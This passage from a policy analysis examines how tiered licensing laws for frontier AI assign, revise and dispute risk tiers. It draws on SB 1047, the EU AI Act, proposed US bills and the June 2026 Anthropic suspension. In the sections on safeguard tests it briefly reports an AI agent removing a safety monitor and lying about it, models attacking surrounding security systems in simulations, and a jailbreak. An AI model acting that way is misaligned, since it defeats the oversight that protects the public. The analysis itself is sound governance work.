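C is the saving from the lighter duties. L is the extra expected harm those duties allow if the model is dangerous, and p is the chance that a model is dangerous even though the tests cleared it.

With illustrative figures of C = $50 million and L = $5 billion, p must be below 1%. L is smaller than the cost of a disaster because the full duties would not prevent every disaster. It would be $5 billion if lighter duties raised the chance of a $500 billion disaster by one percentage point. The table shows the highest tolerable p for other invented values:

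| Extra expected harm from a false low (L) | Saving of $10 million | Saving of $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 2% | 10% |
| $5 billion | 0.2% | 1% |
| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.1% |

The value of p depends on which models licensees submit for relief as well as on the quality of the tests. Suppose licensees submit 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous, and the tests miss a fifth of dangerous models and clear 95% of harmless ones. The tests then clear 20 dangerous models and 855 harmless ones, so p is 20 ÷ 875, or 2.3%. The expected harm is $114 million per cleared model, more than twice the saving.

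If only 20 of the 1,000 applicants are dangerous, the same tests clear four of them and 931 harmless models, so p is about 0.4% and relief is worthwhile. Relief is therefore easier to justify for a model much less capable than those anyone can download than for one near the frontier, even if both get the same test results.

A regulator could not confirm from experience that p is below 1%. To be 95% confident, it would have to examine about 300 cleared models and find no false lows. If the law covered 15 developers, each with two new models a year, reaching 300 would take ten years, and by then both the models and the tests would have changed. The regulator's estimate of p will therefore remain partly a judgement.

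Changing L is more practical. If a common floor of weight security, containment and incident reporting cut L from $5 billion to $500 million, the regulator could tolerate a p of up to 10%, and relief would be worthwhile in both examples.

A drafter should also apply the rule to each duty separately. Suppose $1 million of the $50 million saving comes from a lighter audit, which adds $10 million of expected harm if the model is a false low. The other $49 million comes from weaker security, which adds $4.99 billion of expected harm in that case. At p = 2.3%, only the lighter audit is worth allowing.

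The cost of testing reduces the saving. If the law requires an extra $20 million of evaluation only to decide whether to grant relief, the net saving is $30 million and p must be below 0.6%. C could also include the benefits of an earlier release, which Caputo and colleagues would like to count eventually but consider too hard to measure for now.

### Tests that can only raise a tier

A law can set a model's starting tier by compute or spending and allow test results to move the model only to a higher tier, so a low result does not bring lighter duties.

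Suppose the upper tier starts at 10²⁷ FLOP. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP starts in the lower tier and moves up if tests find a dangerous ability. If the tests miss it, the model stays in the lower tier, as it would under a law based on compute alone. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP starts in the upper tier and stays there even if it does badly on a test, so adding tests to a compute-based law can increase protection but not reduce it.

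Such a law still gives some dangerous models lighter duties than a strict uniform regime would, because their compute may put them in too low a tier and the tests may fail to correct this. It also doesn't reduce the duties of a developer that used a lot of compute to produce a weak model. Since a test can only add to a developer's duties, developers would have good reason to test as little as possible, so the law has to make the tests compulsory.

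### Top-tier duties until the developer earns relief

Kasirzadeh would put the burden of proof on the developer, at least at the higher levels. Where severe harm is possible and experts disagree about safety, the developer would have to show that the model is safe enough before deploying or scaling it. A tiered law could do this by extending the presumption of danger described earlier for weight security, so that the developer of every untested model starts with all the top-tier duties.

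This changes what happens when evidence is missing or unclear. Astra would have been in the top tier before OpenAI had any results, and GPT-5.6 Sol would have stayed there because nobody could show that its time horizon was under 24 hours. In such cases the reply defeats the premise that a low result brings lighter duties, because the duties are not reduced while the result is uncertain.

Starting at the top tier fails when testers are confident but wrong, because the developer then gets lighter requirements for a dangerous model, as expected under the dependence argument. It also makes lighter requirements depend on proof that the model lacks an ability, which evaluations are worst at providing.

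A regulator should therefore want evidence besides a failed test. For instance, it could compare the model's compute and perplexity with those of models that anyone can download, and refuse relief if the model is well ahead. Some duties should not be open to relief. Caputo and colleagues suggest that protection against the theft of weights may be worth requiring whatever it costs.

### Evaluations under a uniform regime

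Defenders of tiers can reply that uniform regimes also depend on evaluations, because a requirement for adequate safeguards is meaningless unless someone tests them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a process in which the company evaluates both the model and its safeguards before moving to the next stage.

Tests of safeguards were central to OpenAI's decision to release Astra. When testers tried to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had other safeguards behind these refusals, but a regulator would still have to decide whether an 8.5% failure rate was acceptable. That depends on what the model could help an attacker do, so even a uniform regime needs a capability evaluation to make that decision.

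This reply defeats the premise that licensing protects the public even when tests miss a danger, but only for the decision to approve a model. A uniform regime can still require a developer whose tests found no danger to secure its model weights, keep records and report incidents. A law that reduces those duties for models with low scores relies on evaluations for more than the approval decision.

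Safeguard tests can also falsely reassure regulators. OpenAI put models in simulations based on the Hugging Face break-in to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. In October, OpenAI disclosed that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA. The simulations tested for a different kind of misconduct, so the incident does not show that their results were wrong. But a regulator that had relied on those results to relax OpenAI's duties to monitor Astra would have done so shortly before OpenAI needed that monitoring.

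## Who assigns the tier

OpenAI itself assigned Astra to its Critical level. A licensing law could leave that decision with the developer, or give it to a regulator or a licensed private assessor. A government can also decide case by case without publishing tiers, as the United States did with two Anthropic models in June 2026.

Who assigns the tier matters most when the trigger calls for judgement. Under the FRONTIER Act, training records and accounts determine a developer's tier, so an auditor could catch a false claim fairly easily. With a capability trigger, two competent people could look at METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol and put the model in different tiers.

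| Who assigns the tier | What it knows | What it gains from a low tier | How fast it can act | Who bears the burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Most about the model, less about likely attackers | Lower costs and an earlier release | At once, even before training | The government, afterwards |
| Regulator | What developers report, plus its own tests and intelligence | Less work and less conflict with industry | Weeks or months | Whoever the statute names |
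| Licensed private assessor | What the developer shows it, plus experience with other developers | Repeat business, if the developer chooses it | Weeks for a shallow review, months for a deep one | The developer, who has to satisfy the assessor |
| Officials deciding case by case | Whatever reaches them, including secret reports | Nothing fixed, since politics can pull either way | Hours | In practice, the developer |

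### Self-classification under SB 1047

Early versions of California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), let developers classify their own models. The developer of a covered model normally had the full set of duties, including protecting the model against theft, being able to shut it down and writing a safety protocol. A developer could avoid most of these duties by determining that its model qualified for a "limited duty exemption".

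Under the June 5, 2024 version, the developer needed reasonable assurance that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon, or $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer had to leave a margin for safety and allow for later modifications. Earlier drafts were stricter and required the developer to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of such a capability.

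A developer could claim the exemption before training if it expected the model to be no more capable than one already exempt, or than a smaller model that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities. Otherwise it could claim the exemption after training if the model passed tests the developer had chosen in its own safety protocol. In both cases the developer would certify its reasons under penalty of perjury. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would review the certifications once a year, but the developer would not have to wait for approval. If the claim was based on tests, the state might not see the reasons until 30 days after release.

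If a company wrongly exempted a model, its competitors could use that model as their comparison and exempt equally dangerous ones.

Under the bill, a developer that made a good-faith error stayed in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the full duties. An exemption was "unreasonable", and gave no protection, if the developer had ignored a foreseeable risk or a foreseeable weakness in its tests. A weakness counted as foreseeable once any developer of a comparable model had identified it, even if that developer had not published the finding. A company could therefore be at fault for missing a weakness that only a competitor knew about.

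Opponents exaggerated somewhat when they objected that developers could face perjury charges over a forecast about a model they had not trained yet, since perjury requires a knowing falsehood. More seriously, the exemption removed the security duties during training, when thieves might take the weights. The bill also required developers to report stolen weights only for models without an exemption, so California might never have learned that someone had stolen a wrongly exempted model.

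The fines were low too. A first violation could cost up to 10% of the market price of the training compute, or $12 million for a model that used $120 million of compute. If the full duties cost $30 million, the illustrative figure used earlier for a license, a developer that cared only about the fine would save $18 million by falsely claiming an exemption, even if it was certain to be caught. The real deterrents were perjury charges, damages and a court-ordered shutdown.

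Later amendments removed the exemption, the Frontier Model Division and the perjury penalty. The final text had no lighter class, so developers no longer had anything to classify. It gave every covered developer the same basic duties and required a yearly outside audit from 2026.

Medical device firms in the United States also place their own products, but they choose from categories the Food and Drug Administration has already written. The agency has sorted about 1,700 generic types of device into three classes, and a manufacturer looks for the type that matches its product. A new device that matches none of them stays in class III, the strictest, until the manufacturer persuades the agency to move it. A firm that is unsure can ask the agency which class applies.

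Fixed categories leave firms less room to favour themselves, but the regulator can still get them wrong or apply them loosely. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office found that the Food and Drug Administration was still clearing some class III medical devices through a lighter review, more than 30 years after Congress had created the classes. This was a failure by the regulator, so it is little evidence of how often manufacturers choose the wrong class.

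A frontier AI regulator could borrow the rule for new devices more easily than the catalogue of 1,700 known device types. No such catalogue exists for frontier models, and legislators worry most about models unlike any before them. Under the device rule, those models would start in the top tier.

### How the EU assigns systemic-risk status

Under Article 51 of the *EU AI Act*, a general-purpose model belongs in the heavier "systemic risk" class if it has high-impact capabilities or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The procedure has four parts:

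1. *Presumption.* Crossing the Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold starts the procedure.
2. *Notification.* Article 52 of the Act gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission, counted from when the model meets the condition or when it becomes known that it will. A company planning a large run may therefore have to notify before training is finished.
3. *Rebuttal.* The provider can argue in its notification that the model, despite its high capabilities, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. As the accounting firm EY (2025) explains, the Commission then decides whether the provider has substantiated this well enough.
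4. *Designation.* The Commission can also place a model in the heavier class on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. This covers providers that failed to notify and models below the compute line. The criteria include evaluated capabilities, number of users and access to tools, according to guidance from the European Commission.

A provider that disagrees with a designation must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment. Under the text published by the European Commission, it also needs reasons that have arisen since the decision.

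Who bears the burden of proof depends on whether a model's training compute exceeds the threshold. The provider of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP has to show that it does not belong in the stricter tier. If a company used distillation to reach the same capability with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the Commission has to notice the model and show that it does belong there. Some of the Commission's criteria also work poorly before release, when a model has few or no users.

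It is unclear whether the Commission had designated any model by December 2026. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, which should eventually show how it uses its power to designate them.

A regulator that assigns tiers also needs staff who can challenge a developer's evidence. The US government's testing unit, known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) adds that the unit has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. If one high-assurance audit costs several million dollars a year, as estimated earlier, the unit's whole budget would cover only a few developers.

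The unit's independence is also a concern. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the unit's officials to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that political staff could alter or mute the unit's findings, although others think the arrangement could bring it more influence and money. A statute that lets such a unit assign tiers should require it to publish its reasons, with dangerous details removed, so outsiders can check whether it treats similar models alike.

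A US licensing law may not be able to put the whole burden of proof on developers. If courts decide that the First Amendment protects a model's software or outputs, the law would need clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, and the government would have to justify a refusal. A presumption that a model is dangerous is probably easier to defend when it triggers security duties than when it blocks a release.

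### Private assessors and who pays them

A private assessor could assign tiers if the regulator lacks the staff. Under the main US proposals, assessors would instead judge safeguards or compliance, as independent verification organizations (IVOs) would under the FRONTIER Act. The proposals' arrangements for choosing and paying assessors would matter just as much if assessors also assigned tiers.

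Under OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, large developers would hire an independent auditor every year, and CAISI would certify assessors and evaluate the most capable models before release. Khan (2026) reviewed the blueprint provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research group. She objected that the developer would choose and pay the auditor, and suggested rotating auditors or having someone else select them.

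She also doubted that enough qualified auditors exist. Certified private assessors make sense when a government has too many assessments to do itself, but she counted only about five frontier developers. Government assessors might start sooner, be more independent and work more easily with classified information. Khan accepted that a mixture of government and private assessors could be reasonable if the number of models grows.

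Even an assessor with no financial tie to a developer could assign too low a tier if developers had shaped the test in their own favour. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with the companies it will test to develop ways of measuring recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. Khan warned that whoever defines that benchmark decides what counts as dangerous.

The blueprint also lets a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI misses its deadline, and CAISI could not block a release in any case. Khan would prefer a limited extension of the deadline over automatic permission. The same default would be dangerous in a tiered law, because an overloaded assessor would leave models in the lowest tier. A safer rule would keep an unassessed model in the higher tier, set a deadline for the assessor, and give the developer a quick appeal.

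Anthropic's draft bill would have evaluators register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to report it to the department. Banning outcome-based fees stops a developer from paying directly for a favourable result, but an evaluator could still be lenient in the hope of being hired again.

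Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would remove more of the developer's control. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026, starts from the view that no healthy IVO market exists, and would bring in private assessors over three phases:

| Phase | Who examines each risk area |
|---|---|
| One | Government examiners only |
| Two | Government examiners, plus an accredited IVO that the developer chooses |
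| Three | One accredited IVO that the developer chooses and another that the government assigns |

Developers would pay all examination fees into a fund run by the regulator, which would pass them on to the IVOs. Assessors would rotate, and a marked difference between two assessments would lead to a review. Under a tiered law, the model should stay in the higher of the two proposed tiers until the review ends.

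ARI lets IVOs check whether a developer follows its safety framework, but only the government may judge whether the framework is adequate. Choosing a tier is closer to judging adequacy, because the tier determines how much protection the public gets. ARI's reasoning therefore supports having private assessors gather evidence and officials make the final assignment.

The plan needs many assessors. ARI lists five risk areas, so five developers would need 50 examinations per cycle in phase three, 25 of them by assessors the government had picked. ARI would also cap the share of revenue an IVO could earn from one developer. An IVO that earned all its revenue equally from those five developers would get 20% from each. A cap below 20% would force it to find other work, which explains why ARI wants to adjust the cap to the size of the market.

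ARI does not assume that the market will ever mature. Government examiners would keep doing some of the work in every phase, so that they could repeat an IVO's examination and compare results. Without its own examiners, a regulator might have to accept a weak assessor because it had nobody else to send.

### The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, now needed a government license to use the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The company had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo. It could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

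No other arrangement described here would have let officials act as quickly, but they have put very little on record about how they decided. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, yet restricted foreign nationals of every country. The letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. A lawsuit filed on June 23 argued that using a model remotely is not an export at all.

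Anthropic and the US government disagree about the danger. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials gave the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the technique identified a few minor, already known software flaws, and concluded that other public models could find them too.

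In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave a very different account. Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Without a published threshold, an outsider could not tell whether the model had crossed a line, even if both sides agreed on the facts.

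In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said CAISI makes such assessments and that no review by other departments was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export license applications, but this kind of letter does not need their formal approval.

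The government also seems to have treated similar cases differently. Rozenshtein notes that it reportedly did not plan to put such controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. However, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. There may have been good technical reasons for the difference, but nobody can check them against a published standard.

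Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision to impose them arbitrary because it was not based on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold. Anthropic itself supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases if a statute sets a fair and transparent process.

The voluntary arrangement that followed has more structure. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the June executive order directs security agencies to build a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities and lets developers ask whether an unreleased model qualifies as covered. But the framework was still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration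 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) considers the framework voluntary in name only.

A government can reasonably keep its test questions secret, since developers could train a model on published ones. It can still publish the danger it is testing for, the test procedure and the consequences of a high result.

A tiered law may still need a power to act quickly on dangers its tiers did not anticipate. ARI would let senior officials issue an emergency order that lapses after 72 hours unless they ask a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold the order. Under that rule, the June order would have expired at 5:21 p.m. on June 15 unless the government had gone to court.

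### Typical errors and the checks that catch them

A dangerous ability that every test misses will mislead all four kinds of assigner, so the checks below mainly catch bias, haste and neglect.

| Who assigns the tier | Errors it tends to make | Checks that catch them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | False lows, especially when tests are unclear or a high tier is expensive | Top tier by default for unfamiliar models; random retests by the regulator; incident reports even from exempt models; penalties larger than the savings |
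| Regulator | Overlooks models below the compute line; keeps weak models too high to avoid blame; decides late | Alerts from outside scientists; a right to rebut; published reasons; deadlines, with the higher tier applying in the meantime |
| Licensed private assessor | Goes easy on a client that pays it; repeats flaws in a shared test | Assignment by the government; fees through a common fund; a second assessor; repeat examinations by government staff |
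| Officials deciding case by case | Treat similar models differently; act on weak evidence or political motives | Criteria fixed in advance; written reasons; automatic expiry; prompt court review |

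## When a model or developer changes tier

A regulator can place a model in one tier in January and find by June that it belongs in another, because the developer may have trained it further or connected it to new software, or an outsider may have found an ability that the tests missed. A tiered law therefore needs rules for detecting such changes, deciding which ones matter and giving developers time to adjust.

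### Changes that can move a model

| Change | Training compute trigger | Spending trigger | Capability trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | Detects it if the law keeps a running total | Detects it only if the cost takes the developer over a line | Detects it if someone retests the model |
| New tools and surrounding software | Misses it | Mostly misses it, because the work is cheap | Detects it if testers use the same tools |
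| More inference compute | Misses it | Misses it if only development costs count | Detects it if testers allow the model as much |
| Release of weights | Misses it | Misses it | Detects the added danger only if testers remove the safeguards first |
| Newly discovered capability | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it once a test covers that ability |
| New safeguards | Misses them | May raise the tier if safety spending counts | Misses them unless testers also test the safeguards |

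Further training can move a model into a higher tier without any launch or announcement. Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and later adds 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning to improve its coding, bringing the total to 1.01 × 10²⁶. The FRONTIER Act adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run, so this routine update would make it a frontier model, and the developer would know only if it had kept a running total of training compute.

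Releasing a model's weights changes neither the compute total nor the spending total. It is also the one change in the table that nobody can reverse, so the law should require a review before any release, whatever the model's tier.

### Defining a substantial modification

Most changes to a model are too small to justify a new assessment, so a law has to define which changes require one. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives defines a "substantial modification" as a change that significantly alters how a model is deployed and makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are a new fine-tuning option, a new feature and the release of weights. A regulation with a 180-day deadline would set more detailed criteria (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026).

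The definition is partly circular, because a developer needs to know whether a change requires an assessment before it has assessed the change. It also covers only deployment, which under the bill means giving outsiders access. Giving an internal agent access to the internet would therefore not count as a substantial modification, even though the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was internal. And a developer that retrained a model but offered it in the same way could argue that the model was neither new nor substantially modified, and so needed no new transparency report.

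A licensing law could instead count any of the following, for internal models as well as released ones. The numbers are only illustrations.

- Further training that adds 10% or more to the model's compute
- Tools that let the model run code, reach the internet or control equipment
- A tenfold increase in the inference compute that a user can spend on one task
- Removal or weakening of a safeguard on which the last assessment relied
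- Any planned release of weights

The law should measure each change from the last full assessment, not the last version. Otherwise a developer could increase compute by 9% in each of ten updates, stay under the 10% threshold every time, and end up with 2.4 times the original amount.

A tiered law also needs a rule for copies and descendants of a model. The FRONTIER Act has a good one, but uses it only for emergency orders. Unless the order provides otherwise, an order on a model also covers any version made by fine-tuning, merging with another model, pruning (deleting some of the weights) or quantization (storing the weights less precisely). It also covers later models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs. A tiered law could similarly place a derived model in its parent's tier until the developer shows that it is weaker. This default would sometimes be too strict, since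 a small distilled model may lack its parent's dangerous ability.

### Scheduled and event-driven reviews

A fixed review date is easy to enforce because nobody can dispute whether it has arrived. Proposed intervals range from the monthly tests in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill to the ten-year charters in Representative Jayapal's framework. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that Congress would vote on companies above the framework's $1 billion line, while a new federal authority would approve smaller ones. A drafter who borrowed that line would have to decide what happens to a company that crosses it in the third year of its charter, because waiting seven years for the renewal would defeat the line's purpose.

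Event-driven review reacts faster, but it works only if someone recognises the event and has a duty to report it. The FRONTIER Act combines scheduled and event-driven review for very large developers. Their IVO reports at least every six months. It must also send a supplemental report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, within seven days of concluding that new information, an emergent capability or a material change has invalidated its last favourable finding. The Under Secretary receives the developer's response, with the IVO's opinion of it, within another 21 days.

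The whole exchange can take 28 days, which is quick for a regulator. But only the largest developers have an IVO, so a dangerous ability that emerged at a middle-tier company would not start this process. A licensing law could place the seven-day duty on every licensee, which would add little work until there was something to report.

### Placement before training

Before a training run, a regulator can only provisionally assign a model to a tier, based on the developer's plan, which may change. A developer might plan a run of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, see good results and extend it by 30%, to 1.04 × 10²⁶. If the law required notice only after the run, the developer would have trained a top-tier or licensable model under the wrong duties.

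The law should require developers to state the size of the largest training run they might carry out, assign the model to a tier based on that figure, and forbid developers to exceed it without first giving notice. Developers would have some reason to understate the figure, but the discrepancy would show up in a data centre's records. Once the run ends, the regulator can use the actual compute and the first test results to confirm or correct the tier.

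### How much can change in 90 days

The FRONTIER Act tests a developer's size on the first day of each month. A developer that first qualifies as large then has 90 days to publish its risk framework, hire an auditor and register, and one that first qualifies as very large has 90 days to hire an IVO. (Developers that qualify soon after enactment get longer.)

Suppose that the length of tasks the best models can complete doubles every four months. After m months it has grown by a factor of:

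2^(m ÷ 4)

| Delay | Example in the FRONTIER Act | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Longest wait for the next size test | 1.2 times |
| 90 days | Time allowed after first qualifying | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | Longest gap between IVO reports | 2.8 times |
| 1 year | Longest gap between framework reviews | 8 times |
| 2 years | Longest gap between threshold reviews | 64 times |

A developer whose revenue and spending pass the top-tier thresholds on March 2 first qualifies on April 1 and has until June 30 to hire an IVO. In those 120 days, the length of tasks the best models can handle roughly doubles. If the IVO then took the full six months to write its first report, the regulator would read it ten months after the developer passed the thresholds, when the best models could handle tasks nearly six times as long.

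These figures show how quickly an assessment goes out of date, but they are a much weaker measure of danger. A model that can work eight times as long is not eight times as dangerous. The ability to complete long tasks matters for cyberattacks that a model carries out alone. Even a 50% success rate is worrying there, because an attacker who can make five independent attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. But a model may need only minutes to help someone through one difficult step in making a pathogen. The trend also describes successive new models, and a model already on the market does not improve unless somebody changes how it is trained, equipped or used.

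A regulator also could not reliably measure growth over such short periods. METR's standard 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol ran from 5 to 40 hours, an eightfold range equal to a full year of growth at this rate.

### Which duties can wait

No single grace period suits every duty. Ninety days is plenty of time to write a framework but far too little to build an isolated data centre. It is too long for weight security, because a thief could steal the weights in a single day. The FRONTIER Act puts weight security in the framework, so a newly large developer would have no duty under the bill to protect its weights until the 90 days were over, and it could also release a more capable model on the 89th day.

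A better rule would set separate deadlines. Duties that need only a decision, such as restricting access to the weights and preserving logs, could start at once. Developers could have 90 days to adopt a framework and appoint an auditor. Construction could take longer, provided the developer did not release or substantially modify the model until the work was finished. That condition would make a long grace period safer and give the developer a reason to hurry. Long transitions without it are risky. Silicon Valley Bank, for example, failed in 2023 before some of the duties of its new regulatory category had taken effect.

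The bill's 90-day grace period runs from when a developer "first" qualifies for a tier. Read literally, this wording gives no second grace period to a developer that drops out of a tier and later returns. That stops companies from leaving and re-entering a tier to get more time, although one that returned after five years might reasonably need some.

### The cliff at a tier boundary

One more dollar of spending can subject a developer to a full set of new duties. Suppose the middle tier starts at $1 billion in spending and its duties cost $5 million a year to meet (an invented figure). A developer at $999 million is considering a $2 million project that would earn a yearly profit of $3 million. The project would push the developer over the threshold, and after paying for the new duties it would lose $2 million a year on the project. The developer might well drop it, even if it was harmless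 or improved safety.

*Phased duties* make the step smaller. If the law added a third of the duties at $800 million, a third at $900 million and the rest at $1 billion, the project would add about $1.7 million in new costs and would still be worth doing. But the regulator would have to enforce three thresholds, and some developers would pay earlier. The law could also phase the duties in over time after a single crossing, but this would delay protections and hardly change the incentive for a developer that plans ahead. Fees and audit hours can grow smoothly with spending, but a developer cannot sensibly scale the protection of its weights in the same way.

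*Early preparation* requires developers near a threshold to get ready for the next tier. The longer the work takes, the earlier it has to start. Suppose the top tier starts at 10²⁷ FLOP and a developer's largest run grows fourfold each year. If preparation takes six months, it has to start when the developer's runs reach half the threshold, or 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If it takes two years, it has to start at one-sixteenth of the threshold, or 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is below a 10²⁶ entry threshold, so the requirement would apply to a company that does not need a license yet. Some developers would also pay to prepare for a tier they never reach. If ten developers each spent $4 million and only four crossed the threshold, the other six would have spent $24 million preparing for requirements that never applied to them.

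*Averaging* prevents one unusual month from moving a developer to another tier. The FRONTIER Act's 36-month totals have this effect, but they also delay the response to real changes. A developer that has long spent $20 million a month has a 36-month total of $720 million. If it triples its spending to $60 million a month, the total rises by $40 million a month and takes seven months to reach $1 billion. Under the four-month doubling assumption, task length would grow by a factor of 3.4 in those seven months. Averaging is also unsuitable for the compute or capability of individual models, because a developer's weaker models would pull the average below the level of its most dangerous one.

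### Moving down a tier

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer needs no approval to leave a tier. If its 36-month spending is $1.02 billion in April, and a $20 million month then replaces a $60 million month in the window, the total falls to $980 million. From May 1 the developer is no longer large, although its models are the same. A law could prevent this by requiring a developer to stay below the threshold for a year, or to fall below a lower one such as $800 million, before its duties ease. But a shrinking company would then carry expensive duties for longer.

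Where a tier depends on judgement, the developer should have to apply for a lower one, and the evidence should match the reason it gives:

| Reason for the request | Evidence | Duties that could ease |
|---|---|---|
| The compute count was wrong | Training logs and data centre records | All duties above the correct tier |
| Equally capable models are freely available | Side-by-side tests with safeguards removed | Most duties above the common floor |
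| New safeguards reduce misuse | Attempts by outside testers to defeat them | Some customer monitoring, but not weight security |
| The developer deleted the model | Storage and access records, with an outside check for copies | Duties tied to that model |

Filters and customer monitoring run on the developer's own systems, so they don't constrain a thief who copies the weights. Adding or improving these safeguards therefore doesn't justify relaxing weight security, and any relief based on them should end if the developer switches them off.

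The FRONTIER Act's rules for lifting an emergency order offer a partial template for tier changes. Each order must include the criteria for ending it. The Secretary of Commerce has 14 days to decide on a developer's request to lift the order, and can summarily deny a repeat request without substantially new facts. Two weeks would be enough to check a corrected FLOP count, but testing a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability could take months. Employees and outside scientists should be able to submit evidence for a higher tier, since the developer has little reason to ask for one.

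### Duties during a dispute

If a developer could suspend its duties by challenging its tier, it would have an incentive to do so. The FRONTIER Act removes that incentive for emergency orders, which take effect on delivery and stay in force when the developer sues unless the court decides otherwise. The developer can request an expedited hearing within 10 days, the Secretary must rule within 30 days of receiving the request, and the government must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, so if the developer and the Secretary both used all their time, the Secretary would have five days left to issue a final order.

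Deadlines this tight also suit tier disputes, because they limit how much a regulator's mistake can cost a developer. At the illustrative $30 million a year for full duties, a 60-day dispute would cost about $4.9 million. The law could reduce that cost by applying only duties the developer can later drop, such as tighter access controls and a pause on new releases, and postponing construction until the dispute ends.

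### Changes under a uniform regime

A uniform regime avoids much of this. The FRONTIER Act has three tiers, and a developer can also be outside the law, so there are 12 possible moves between positions. A uniform law has only two, into the regime and out of it. Under a uniform law, developers have no lighter tier to ask for, and a newly discovered ability in a model does not change which duties a licensee has.

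Entering a uniform regime is harder, though, because all the duties apply at once. A developer that crossed the entry threshold would face the full $30 million, while a tiered law might start it on a fraction of that. A uniform law therefore needs grace periods, early preparation and a rule for training runs that exceed their plan at least as much as a tiered law does.

A licensing regime also needs to define substantial modification. When a regulator approves a model for release, it approves a particular set of weights with particular tools and safeguards. If the developer can then add internet access or publish the weights under the same license, the approval covers a system that nobody has assessed. But requiring a fresh application for every update would overwhelm the regulator and delay security fixes. A workable rule would let developers make minor updates after notifying the regulator,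 and require approval before a substantial modification takes effect.

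## How biosafety and nuclear licensing grade their requirements

Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes and companies that hold nuclear material have worked under graded requirements for decades. Biosafety precautions depend on the organism and on what the staff do with it, while nuclear security depends mainly on the type and weight of the material. Biosafety officials have had to decide how to treat organisms that nobody has studied yet. Nuclear regulators have had to deal with buyers who could stay in a low category by splitting their purchases.

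### Risk groups and biosafety levels

Biosafety uses two four-step scales that are easy to confuse. Risk groups classify organisms, while biosafety levels (BSLs) classify laboratories, including their equipment and the way people work in them.

| Number | Risk group (the organism) | Biosafety level (the laboratory) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unlikely to make healthy people ill | Basic good practice, such as washing hands and keeping food out |
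| 2 | Causes disease but is unlikely to spread through the community; treatment usually exists | Adds restricted access, and ventilated safety cabinets for work that creates splashes or airborne droplets |
| 3 | Causes serious disease and may spread; treatment usually exists | Adds inward airflow and requires cabinets for all open work |
| 4 | Causes serious disease and spreads easily; treatment usually does not exist | Adds an isolated area, with air-supplied suits or fully enclosed cabinets |

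An organism's risk group number often matches the biosafety level required for working with it, but it does not have to. The trade magazine Lab Manager describes a biosafety level as the conclusion of a risk assessment, so one organism can require different levels for different work.

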